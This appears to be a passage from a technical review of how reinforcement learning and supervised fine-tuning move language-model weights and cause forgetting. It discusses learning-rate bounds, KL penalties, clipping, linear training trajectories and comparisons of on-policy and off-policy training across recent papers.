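*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶ as standard for reinforcement learning, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. In the paper's GRPO runs, rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable. At 10⁻⁶, 1,000 steps move a weight by at most about 0.001. That is 10% of a weight of 0.01, which the paper describes as a typical size, or 5% of a weight of 0.02.

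| Learning rate | Steps | Distance if every step has the same sign | Typical distance if signs are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.001 (5% of 0.02) | 0.00003 (0.2%) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 400 | 0.0012 (6%) | 0.00006 (0.3%) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20,000 | 0.02 (100%) | 0.00014 (0.7%) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 0.05 (250%) | 0.0016 (8%) |

The third column assumes that the ratio of m to √v never exceeds 1. With Adam's default settings, the ratio can briefly reach several times that when large gradients follow a long run of small ones, because m reflects roughly the last ten steps and v the last thousand. Miahi and Belilovsky give 10 as a safe upper bound. They argue that the ratio normally stays near or below 1, but they did not measure it. The table also assumes a constant learning rate (a cosine schedule that decays to zero halves the total) and does not account for weight decay or updates lost to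 rounding.

The last column matters because gradients in reinforcement learning are noisy, and steps in opposite directions cancel. If the signs were random, a weight would typically end √n learning rates from its start after n steps. Real training lies somewhere between the two columns, but a little consistency is enough to move it away from the random case. If 3% of each step always points the same way, that part moves the weight about as far in 1,000 steps as the random part does.

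The bound restricts weight changes substantially at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, a rate more typical of supervised fine-tuning, it allows a weight to move by more than twice its own size, so it rules out almost nothing. Even a 5% cap on weight changes does little to limit how much outputs can change, because a far smaller change in the right direction can alter behaviour greatly.

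### When stopping early equals a penalty

For one idealized kind of training, the total step size determines the final outputs exactly. Suppose that the policy is a table with a separate probability for every response, and that every response has a fixed, known reward. Each update multiplies the probability of response y by exp(η · r(y)) and renormalizes, which is called an exponentiated-gradient update. Over many updates the factors multiply, so

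πₙ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(S · r(y)), where S = η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ

The optimal policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). If training starts from the reference model, stopping at S with no penalty gives the same policy when β = 1/S. For example, stopping at S = 10 with no penalty is equivalent to training to convergence with β = 0.1.

On the task with a 10% starting success rate, 20 updates of size 0.1 raise the rate to 45%, and 100 updates raise it to 99.96%. These are the same success rates as in the earlier table for β = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

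Each of these updates also solves a small penalized problem, with the current policy as the reference model and β equal to 1/η. Training this way is equivalent to resetting the reference model after every update. Optimization theorists call this mirror descent, and *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) uses it to analyze a version of PPO with a KL penalty.

Adam's learning rates can't be used as the step sizes in S, so 1,000 steps at 10⁻⁶ do not correspond to a β of 1,000. The step sizes in S are for exponentiated-gradient updates, which change log-probabilities directly and have twice the effect when every reward is doubled. Adam changes weights, and Gao and colleagues note that the scale of the loss does not affect it. In a run with no penalty, doubling the rewards therefore leaves Adam's steps essentially unchanged.

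### Why a network leaves this path

Ordinary policy-gradient training differs from exponentiated-gradient training even when the policy is a simple table. Suppose the table stores a score for each response and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A policy-gradient step changes the score of y by an amount proportional to

π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

The factor π(y) is the difference. It slows learning about rare responses, however good they are.

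If a model gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 5% of the time, a decent one (reward 0.9) 65% of the time and a useless one (reward 0) 30% of the time, its average reward is 0.635. The gradient raises the decent answer's logit about nine times as fast as the excellent answer's, and at first the excellent answer becomes less likely even though the average reward rises. An exponentiated-gradient update would make the excellent answer more likely from the start.

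Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the severe form of this problem coverage collapse in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They construct a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Policy-gradient training then makes that response exponentially unlikely, even as the average reward rises throughout, and needs exponentially many steps to recover. This happens with exact gradients and no parameters shared between responses, so neither sampling noise nor the network's architecture causes the collapse.

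A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get near the maximum reward, but a weak penalty pulls back strongly only after the best response has almost disappeared. Huang and colleagues prove that regular resets can avoid this, because each round can use a strong penalty and still build on the last one's progress. This fits Ackermann and colleagues' finding that resets often beat a constant penalty with the same ideal optimum. However, the convergence proofs for specific algorithms assume frozen features, while real training changes the whole network.

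The penalized optimum is the closest policy to the starting model, in reverse KL, among all policies with the same average reward. A network that leaves the ideal path and stops at that reward is therefore further away. Gao and colleagues found that penalty strength did not affect the gold score at a given KL. This is therefore an empirical result about their models, which the algebra alone does not guarantee.

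### Clipping limits speed

PPO and its relatives limit each round of updates by clipping. For every sampled token, the program computes ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives the standard objective, which averages

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ε is the clipping range, often 0.2, and A is the advantage, which is positive if the response did better than expected. With ε at 0.2 and A positive, the objective stops rising once ρ passes 1.2, so the token no longer contributes a gradient. When A is negative, the same happens once ρ falls below 0.8.

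After a round of updates, the new policy generates fresh responses and ρ resets to 1, so the changes can add up across rounds. A token whose probability rises by 20% per round goes from 0.1% to over 50% in 35 rounds.

Clipping does not strictly limit how far the model moves, even in a single round. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that PPO cannot keep the ratio ρ inside the clipping range. After clipping removes a token's own gradient, updates for other tokens can still change that token's probability. If a program makes only one update per batch, ρ equals 1 when it computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect.

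PPO's clipping also restrains updates unevenly. According to *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whether an update is clipped depends heavily on the sampled token's probability, which is a poor measure of how much the whole distribution has changed. A token that goes from 0.01% to 0.03% has a ratio of 3, far outside the clipping range, yet the reverse KL is only about 0.0001 nats. A token that falls from 99% to 80% has a ratio of 0.81, just inside the range, but the reverse KL is 0.43 nats if a single alternative gains all the lost probability.

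The roughly quadratic growth of KL in the penalty-free runs by Gao and colleagues has a simple explanation if successive updates agree with each other. For a small weight change δ,

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction in the weights. If successive updates point the same way, δ grows in proportion to the number of steps and KL grows with its square. If they point in random directions, KL grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Quadratic growth therefore suggests that the updates in those runs mostly lined up, and while it lasts, doubling the length of a run quadruples the drift.

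### Lower learning rates and forgetting

Even if lower rates and fewer steps both limit movement, whether a low learning rate keeps the model close depends on when training stops. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained six-million-parameter models on English text until the loss reached a fixed value, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until the loss there reached the same value. They repeated this with many learning rates.

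Lower learning rates led to less forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the steps needed to reach the target without further reducing forgetting. Marek and colleagues explain that training approaches a continuous flow at low rates, so runs at different rates follow nearly the same curve at different speeds.

The travel bound was the same for all those slow runs. A low learning rate caps how far the weights move if the number of steps is fixed, but if training continues until the model has learned the task, the task determines the distance. Even then, a lower rate can avoid the extra damage from large, poorly aimed steps.

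Marek and colleagues also found that they could use a high learning rate with little forgetting if they mixed text from the pretraining distribution into the fine-tuning data, a method known as replay. Replay did not help a model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter in pretraining. That model had so little spare capacity that it could learn Spanish only by losing some of its English. Most of these experiments used models of 46 million parameters or fewer, so the exact trade-offs may differ in large models.

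Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, analyze forgetting one step at a time. They measure it as the rise in loss on old tasks and prove that, for a step with learning rate η on a batch with loss L,

forgetting ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the network. The proof has two parts. A step can change the log-probability of an old example only in proportion to its length, which under SGD is η times the size of the gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, in turn, depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the target, and that gap is at most proportional to √L. A high-loss batch can therefore do more damage, and such batches are most common early in fine-tuning.

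The method, FINCH, sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L, where L is a running average of the loss, and caps it at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives results for models trained on facts about 200 fictional authors. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 53.5% of the questions correctly and Llama-3-8B 52.8%.

| Model and method | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four general benchmarks (points) |
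|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT with a low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, standard SFT | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT with a low learning rate | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, FINCH | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Across two models and three kinds of task, the average benchmark losses added up to 61.9 points with standard SFT and 3.9 with FINCH. The runs with a low learning rate forgot less but also learned much less, which seems to conflict with Marek's results. The most likely explanation is that Marek and colleagues let slow runs continue until they reached the target, while Prashant and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which sets the length of a run in advance.

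FINCH raises the learning rate as the loss falls, so it does not necessarily reduce the total distance the model moves. Its success suggests that forgetting depends on when the large steps occur as well as on how many there are. The theory only partly explains this, because the proof assumes SGD and the experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam. The √L factor relies on a link between gradient size and step length, and Adam's division by √v cancels much of that link. General benchmarks can also miss changes. On Qwen3-4B, FINCH still made the model's stated confidence less accurate, though by less than standard SFT did. These results are relevant to the wider dispute over whether well-tuned SFT can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning.

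### Nearly straight paths

If the updates in reinforcement learning point in similar directions, the weights should follow a nearly straight line. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, using a dozen RLVR settings with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and no KL penalty. For each weight that changed, they fitted a straight line to its value during training. The median R², the share of variance that the line explains, was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every setting.

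Token log-probabilities also changed roughly linearly during training. Wang and colleagues tracked the log-probability of each token in fixed solutions written by the starting model, and the median R² was again above 0.7. Tokens such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely, while "alternatively" became less likely. Exponentiated-gradient training would also change log-probability ratios linearly, but linearity alone does not show that the slope matches the reward.

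One SFT run had a median R² of 0.43 for its weights. A random walk with no trend averages about 0.44, so this figure is not evidence that the weights moved in a steady direction, whereas the RLVR figures are. The SFT run used a learning rate of 10⁻³, while the RLVR runs used 10⁻⁵ or less with AdamW, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight paths to noise in the reward. A single reward for a long response gives little information about any one token, so rare patterns average out and only frequent ones move the weights in a consistent direction. When they added random sign flips to the SFT loss, the median R² rose from 0.43 to 0.58, but too much noise lowered it again. They also prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to one fixed direction, the average gradient of successful responses at the start of training. The proof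 assumes that the model remains near its starting weights, so it cannot explain why the model stays there.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, found an even simpler pattern in three Qwen models trained on mathematics for 500 steps. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction that best described the changes from the starting model at every step. Keeping only the movement along that direction preserved nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The distance moved along it grew almost linearly with the number of steps, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices. They call these trajectories rank-1 because the checkpoints lie close to a single line, though each weight change can still be a high-rank matrix.

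A straight path lets researchers predict later checkpoints without training them. Wei and colleagues estimated the direction and speed from the first part of a run and extended the line. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

| Model | Before training | Trained for 500 steps | Predicted for step 500 from the first 75 | Predicted for step 1,000 from the first 50 | Predicted for step 1,000 from the first 125 |
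|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 66.3% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% | 78.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.0% | 22.7% | 85.6% |

The predictions for step 500 are very good. At step 1,000 they sometimes fail badly, leaving the model worse than before training, and the failures have no consistent pattern. Observing more of the run corrected the prediction for the eight-billion-parameter model but made the one for the four-billion-parameter model much worse. Wei and colleagues suspect that the main direction shifts during training, and by different amounts in different models.

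Wang and colleagues saw the same rise and fall. When they extended a line through the starting weights and the weights at step 300, accuracy peaked at about step 900 and then dropped. Alternating real training with extrapolation worked better because the real steps corrected the direction. A model trained with 20 real steps before every 100 extrapolated ones needed 180 real steps to reach the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 1,100.

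### Do longer runs level off?

Accuracy levels off well before the weights stop moving. In the Wei experiments, the Qwen2.5 checkpoint predicted for step 100 already had 84% of the full run's improvement. Accuracy had reached a plateau by step 500, but the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed. Adam may explain this. The gradient shrinks as the model solves more problems, but Adam rescales it, so the steps need not shrink as long as the gradient keeps a consistent direction.

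When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, a model's outputs can stop changing even if its weights do not, because the nearest solution that earns full reward is a finite distance from the pretrained model. A learned reward model, like the one Gao and colleagues used in their penalty-free runs, provides no such stopping point.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared released models with their starting checkpoints and counted the weights that were unchanged in bf16, a 16-bit number format. In models trained with reinforcement learning, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged. The lowest figure, 36.3%, was for a model from ProRL, a project that deliberately prolongs reinforcement learning. This is consistent with weights continuing to move as training goes on, but the figure comes from a single model with its own data and algorithm, and a count of changed weights does not measure how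 far they moved.

A fixed KL penalty can make a long run level off. Huang and colleagues cite the ProRL team's observation that the penalty can come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's progress, so that team periodically resets the reference model. Without a penalty, the learning rate and the length of the run limit how far the weights can move. At a constant rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.02 would need 20,000 steps, all in the same direction, to move by its own size. The runs that Wei and Wang studied stopped at 500 and about 1,200 steps.

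## Training on the model's own outputs

The number of steps and the learning rate limit how far any training run moves a model. Reinforcement learning may be limited further because it trains on the model's own responses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually trains on responses from people or another model, and many experiments have found that it damages earlier abilities more than reinforcement learning does. Researchers disagree about whether the source of the responses causes the extra damage or whether SFT runs have used learning rates that were too high.

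### Reweighting and imitation

Training is on-policy when its responses come from the model as it currently stands. To see why this might matter, suppose again that the policy is a table of scores. Write q(y) for the share of demonstrations that give response y. One step of SFT changes the score of y in proportion to

q(y) − π(y)

whereas a policy-gradient step carries the extra factor π(y) described earlier.

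If the only demonstration is a response that the model gives once in a million attempts, SFT still raises that response's score at almost full strength. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), which studies robot-control models, also notes that SFT raises the log-probability of a demonstrated action however improbable it was at the start. In reinforcement learning, the average push is scaled by the response's probability, so it is a million times weaker. A training run that samples 64 responses to each prompt would produce such a response about once in 16,000 prompts, and it can't reward a response that never appears.

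Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward stops once every response is correct, because all the rewards are then equal, whereas SFT continues until the model reproduces the proportions in the demonstrations. In the earlier example, the model gives correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. SFT on demonstrations that all give B moves it 1.20 nats from its starting point, although 90% of its answers were already correct.

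### From sampling to forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues use this difference to argue that reinforcement learning should cause less forgetting than SFT when both reach the same performance on the new task. Many policies solve any given task, and policy-gradient training tends toward the one nearest to the starting model in KL divergence. Forgetting grows with this divergence, which is measured on the new task.

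Most questions can probably be solved by many different policies, since they have many acceptable wordings and derivations. When only one response is correct, such as a particular document identifier, SFT and reinforcement learning train the model toward the same policy. Even the nearest policy that solves a task can be far from the starting model. Conditioning a model on success moves it 2.30 nats in KL divergence if it initially succeeds 10% of the time, and much further if it almost never succeeds.

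The claim about policy gradients rests on a theorem for a finite set of responses and a reward of 1 or 0. The theorem concerns a procedure that repeats two stages. The first stage samples responses from the current policy and discards the wrong ones, which gives samples from the perfect policy nearest to the current one. The second stage fits the model to those samples as well as it can. Under the theorem's assumptions, the procedure converges to the policy closest to the starting model among all the perfect policies the model can represent. A policy-gradient step is one step of gradient descent on the fitting stage.

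The proof assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. It also assumes that at least one of these policies is perfect, and that each fit is exact or the errors over all rounds have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family. The first two assumptions also conflict if taken literally, because every policy in the family gives every response a nonzero probability, and no such policy is perfect if any response is wrong. The nearest perfect policy can then only be a limit that training approaches.

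Real training also takes one gradient step, or a few, where the theorem requires a nearly complete fit. This matters even for a table of scores. In the example, small policy-gradient steps at first raise A's score twice as fast as B's, because A is twice as likely. By the time wrong answers have fallen from 10% to 1%, the ratio of A to B has grown from 2 to about 4. Here is how far that policy has moved, next to two others that are also right 99% of the time:

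| Policy with 99% success | Reverse KL from the starting model (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nearest possible | 0.07 |
| Reached by small policy-gradient steps | 0.11 |
| Gives only B when correct | 1.16 |

So reinforcement learning finds the nearest solution less precisely than the theorem implies, but in this example it still ends far closer than SFT on demonstrations of B does.

The theorem concerns reverse KL, while the claim about forgetting concerns forward KL. This makes no difference for the ideal solution, because at any fixed success rate, the policy that keeps the starting model's relative probabilities within the right answers and within the wrong ones is closest to the starting model by both measures. The restriction to right-or-wrong rewards is a more serious limitation, because with the graded scores of a learned reward model, there is no large set of equally good policies to choose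 the closest from. The argument therefore applies much better to RLVR than to RLHF.

### The experiments behind the argument

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. Reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. SFT used the same prompts, with correct responses from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six general benchmarks for the language model, and on opening and closing drawers for the robot.

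The researchers trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters and compared each method's best trade-offs. As accuracy on the new task rose, earlier abilities hardly changed with reinforcement learning but declined with SFT, most steeply in mathematics. The language-model runs used learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for reinforcement learning and from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT. These ranges overlap, so a much lower learning rate can't be the whole reason for reinforcement learning's advantage in these experiments.

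The team needed hundreds of complete runs to test whether KL accounts for forgetting, so they used the small image experiment described earlier, on a task called ParityMNIST. A network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The team fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about its other pretraining task, recognizing items of clothing. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. They gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but when the team plotted forgetting against forward KL, both fell on the same curve as reinforcement learning. The 96% figure given earlier comes from this curve, and the figure for the language models was 71%.

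They also calculated, for each image, the label probabilities closest to the pretrained network's own that would still give perfect accuracy. SFT on labels from this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning. These results are the paper's strongest evidence that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm. However, each image has only ten possible labels, so SFT can learn the whole distribution. A language model can learn far less about a distribution from a few sampled responses.

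Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT by lowering the probability of wrong responses. To separate this effect from that of the data source, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. One was a simplified version of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, that learns only from correct responses. Another was SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO but without a reference model.

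| Method | Responses from the current model? | Learns from wrong responses? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| REINFORCE, correct responses only | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO | No | Yes | High |
| SFT | No | No | High |

The methods that sampled from the current model also reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence, so learning from mistakes does not explain the difference on this task.

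### How fresh the samples need to be

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using four Llama and Qwen instruct models with one to eight billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge) or on Countdown, and tested it on the other tasks as well as on mathematics and safety. Their SFT data came from Llama 3.3 70B. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on the other tasks by an average of 38.5, while GRPO raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

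Removing GRPO's KL penalty changed little, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, which does not compare responses within a group as GRPO does, usually learned less but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data.

One of their comparisons fits the theory poorly. In Self-SFT, they sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs. Those responses come from the nearest perfect policy, so the theorem implies that Self-SFT should cause very little forgetting. Yet Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, more than the 28.9 it lost after training on responses from the 70B model. Its KL from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for GRPO, so it had clearly not converged to the distribution its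 training data came from. A likely reason is that training on a few fixed responses per prompt, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, concentrated probability on those particular responses.

In Iterative-SFT, the model generated a new set of responses at the start of each epoch. Qwen models trained this way matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with mild or no forgetting, so sampling at every step, as GRPO does, was not needed to limit forgetting. SFT on responses saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

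Chen and colleagues also used a simulation to compare how much old behaviour SFT and reinforcement learning lose. SFT minimizes KL(target, policy), which heavily penalizes a policy for missing any part of the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(policy, target), which penalizes omissions less and so could make it lose more old behaviour. It did lose more when the policy was a single bell curve. By the time each method had learned the new task, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour and reinforcement learning 0.70. The result changed when the policy had two bell curves, one representing old behaviour and the other free to move. Reinforcement learning shifted the free curve and left the other nearly intact, while SFT lost 0.12 of the overlap. When the team moved the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to forget as well. Two bell curves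 are a crude model of a language model, but the simulation suggests that on-policy training protects old behaviour only if the model can learn the new task separately.

### How well KL accounts for forgetting

Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting, with large exceptions. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, with a KL of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, with a KL of 34.9. Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples, and KL values for different tasks are hard to compare. But exceptions also occur within a single task. On MMLU, Llama 1B had a higher KL after SFT than after Self-SFT but forgot less.

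*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests the relationship on alignment itself, using models of several sizes that were trained for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned on grade-school mathematics with settings from mild to aggressive. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL from the safety-trained model grew, but larger models kept higher scores. KL may therefore be useful for ranking runs of one model, but a given KL may not correspond to the same amount of damage in every model.

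Two models can also be equally far from the starting point in their outputs but differ internally. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions. They found 297 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) in the starting model that support its answers to chemistry questions. About 52% of these heads were still part of the corresponding circuit after SFT, and about 68% after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also kept more of its earlier abilities, even though its KL from the starting model was larger.

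This is weaker evidence against *RL's Razor* than it seems. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the benchmarks for earlier abilities, while Shenfeld and colleagues' claim is about KL on the new task. The reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so its KL includes whatever SFT had already added. And results about heads that support chemistry answers provide little direct evidence about other abilities. Still, a second stage of training seems to have moved the outputs further from the original model's while recovering some of what SFT had damaged, which a rule based on distance alone would not predict.

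Shenfeld and colleagues found a similar internal difference when they compared how the models represent passages from Wikipedia. On a similarity measure where 1 means the same local structure, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against the starting model, while the SFT model scored 0.56. In ParityMNIST, however, the size of the change in internal activations explained only 52% to 55% of the variance in forgetting, far less than KL did.

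### One task after another

Most of these experiments train a model on one new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five visual reasoning tasks in turn, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the models were unlikely to have seen in pretraining. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks for Qwen3-VL-4B. GSPO is a relative of GRPO, and CPO is the team's own method.

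| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT but did not eliminate it. The KL penalty raised the four-billion-parameter model's final accuracy but lowered the two-billion-parameter model's from 44.3% to 42.3%. Luo and colleagues explain that the penalty measures KL on the current task's prompts, while forgetting depends on how the outputs change on earlier tasks' prompts. CPO, which needs no old data, penalizes changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Its results show that on-policy sampling alone had left a lot of avoidable forgetting.

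Replay normally reuses the original demonstrations from old tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead proposes storing the model's own responses to earlier prompts, so that SFT can continue unchanged on the new task while the replayed examples keep the model close to its previous behaviour on the old ones.

*Simple Recipe Works* found much less forgetting in robot-control models that learned a series of tasks through plain reinforcement learning. Replacing reinforcement learning with SFT brought back severe forgetting, but so did removing any other ingredient the paper identifies. On-policy data was therefore necessary in that setting but not sufficient. The difference from the vision-language results may depend on how unfamiliar the tasks were, as the bell-curve simulation suggests, but neither experiment tests this.

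### On-policy samples with another target

In self-distillation, the student model trains on its own responses, but a teacher provides the training target. The teacher is a copy of the model that receives extra information, such as a demonstration or a worked solution. The student sees only the prompt and writes a response, so the samples are on-policy. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's at every position in the response.

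In the example with answers A and B, a teacher that has seen a demonstration of B might give B 90% of the time, A 5% and a wrong answer 5%. A student that copies this distribution is right 95% of the time and is 0.83 nats from its starting point in reverse KL. The nearest policy with the same success rate is only 0.02 nats away. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, this excess KL is zero only if the teacher's target matches the nearest policy at every point its responses reach.

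One study compared GRPO with SDPO, a self-distillation method, by training models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO with a frozen teacher learned faster, reaching 56.4% on competition mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four stages, SDPO's score on competition mathematics had fallen to 34.4%, slightly above the 32.7% from before training, and its score on tool use was 9.9%. When the teacher's weights instead moved 5% of the way toward the student's at each step, SDPO's performance fell to near zero after the third stage. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

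Training on a model's own samples does not keep it close to its starting point if the training target is far away. The collapse also shows a risk specific to a teacher that changes during training, which can pick up the student's errors and then reinforce them. Updating the teacher only at intervals, and freezing it in between, avoided much of the damage in the mathematics runs.

### Learning rate or data source?

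Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that SFT has a reputation for forgetting earlier tasks largely because researchers choose its settings only for accuracy on the new task. They reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, then changed only SFT's learning rate and batch size. Each cell below gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

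| Model and new task | SFT, aggressive settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

Retuning removed most of the forgetting in every row. In these reruns, the aggressive SFT settings for the larger model included a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, ten times GRPO's. Joshi and colleagues took that rate from Chen and colleagues' released code, although the appendix to *Retaining by Doing* lists 5 × 10⁻⁶. If Chen and colleagues used the rate in their code, their comparison changed both the learning rate and the data source.

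The retuned runs did not simply move the weights less. For the larger model on MMLU, Joshi and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth and the batch size to an eighth, so training took eight times as many steps. The travel bound from the previous section was therefore 60% larger in the run with no forgetting. In their other experiments, the size of the weight changes did not differ noticeably between harmless and catastrophic settings. This fits the FINCH finding that a few large steps can do damage that many small ones avoid. It may also explain why Self-SFT with a low learning rate never caught up in Chen and colleagues' experiments, even after ten epochs, since their much larger batches meant fewer steps.

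The comparison with GRPO somewhat favours SFT, because Joshi and colleagues chose the SFT settings for retention and did not retune GRPO. Even so, GRPO forgot less in both runs with the smaller model. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun Countdown, because the released demonstrations contained no reasoning. This lack of reasoning also makes Countdown a poor test of on-policy data, since GRPO could reward responses that reasoned first.

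A fairer comparison of SFT and SDFT, another self-distillation method, used Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct, with settings for both methods chosen by the sum of new-task gain and retention.

| New task | SFT: gain, loss on earlier abilities | SDFT: gain, loss on earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6, 1.4 | 37.0, 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5, 2.8 | 28.5, 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3, 9.9 | 26.7, 5.4 |

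The methods were about equal on the first two tasks, where a model could learn a lot while forgetting little. SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam, where it could gain 18.5 points with at most three points of forgetting, compared with 7.3 for SFT. SDFT also worked over a wider range of learning rates, though it too forgot badly when the rate was high enough.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) comes closest to separating the two explanations. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to imitate stronger teachers, and varied the source of the responses, the direction of the KL loss and the learning rate independently. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate and much less on the source of the responses. On-policy data improved results on harder versions of Countdown, but the advantage did not reliably last through later RLVR. Because every run had a teacher to imitate, the experiment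 tests the effect of sampling from the student, but not the effect of reinforcement learning reweighting what the model already does. Tests that use self-distillation have the same limitation.

The main evidence against the learning-rate explanation is still the sweep by Shenfeld and colleagues, which tested both methods across a range of settings and found that reinforcement learning did better. The sweep included SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with batches of 16, much like Joshi and colleagues' gentler settings. It also found that models trained with SFT had to forget a lot to do well on chemistry questions, even at 7 and 14 billion parameters. When Joshi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on questions from the same collection, it lost 1.4 points. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in a later paper from Shenfeld's group, and do not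 know why. Differences in the demonstrations or the evaluation code could be responsible.

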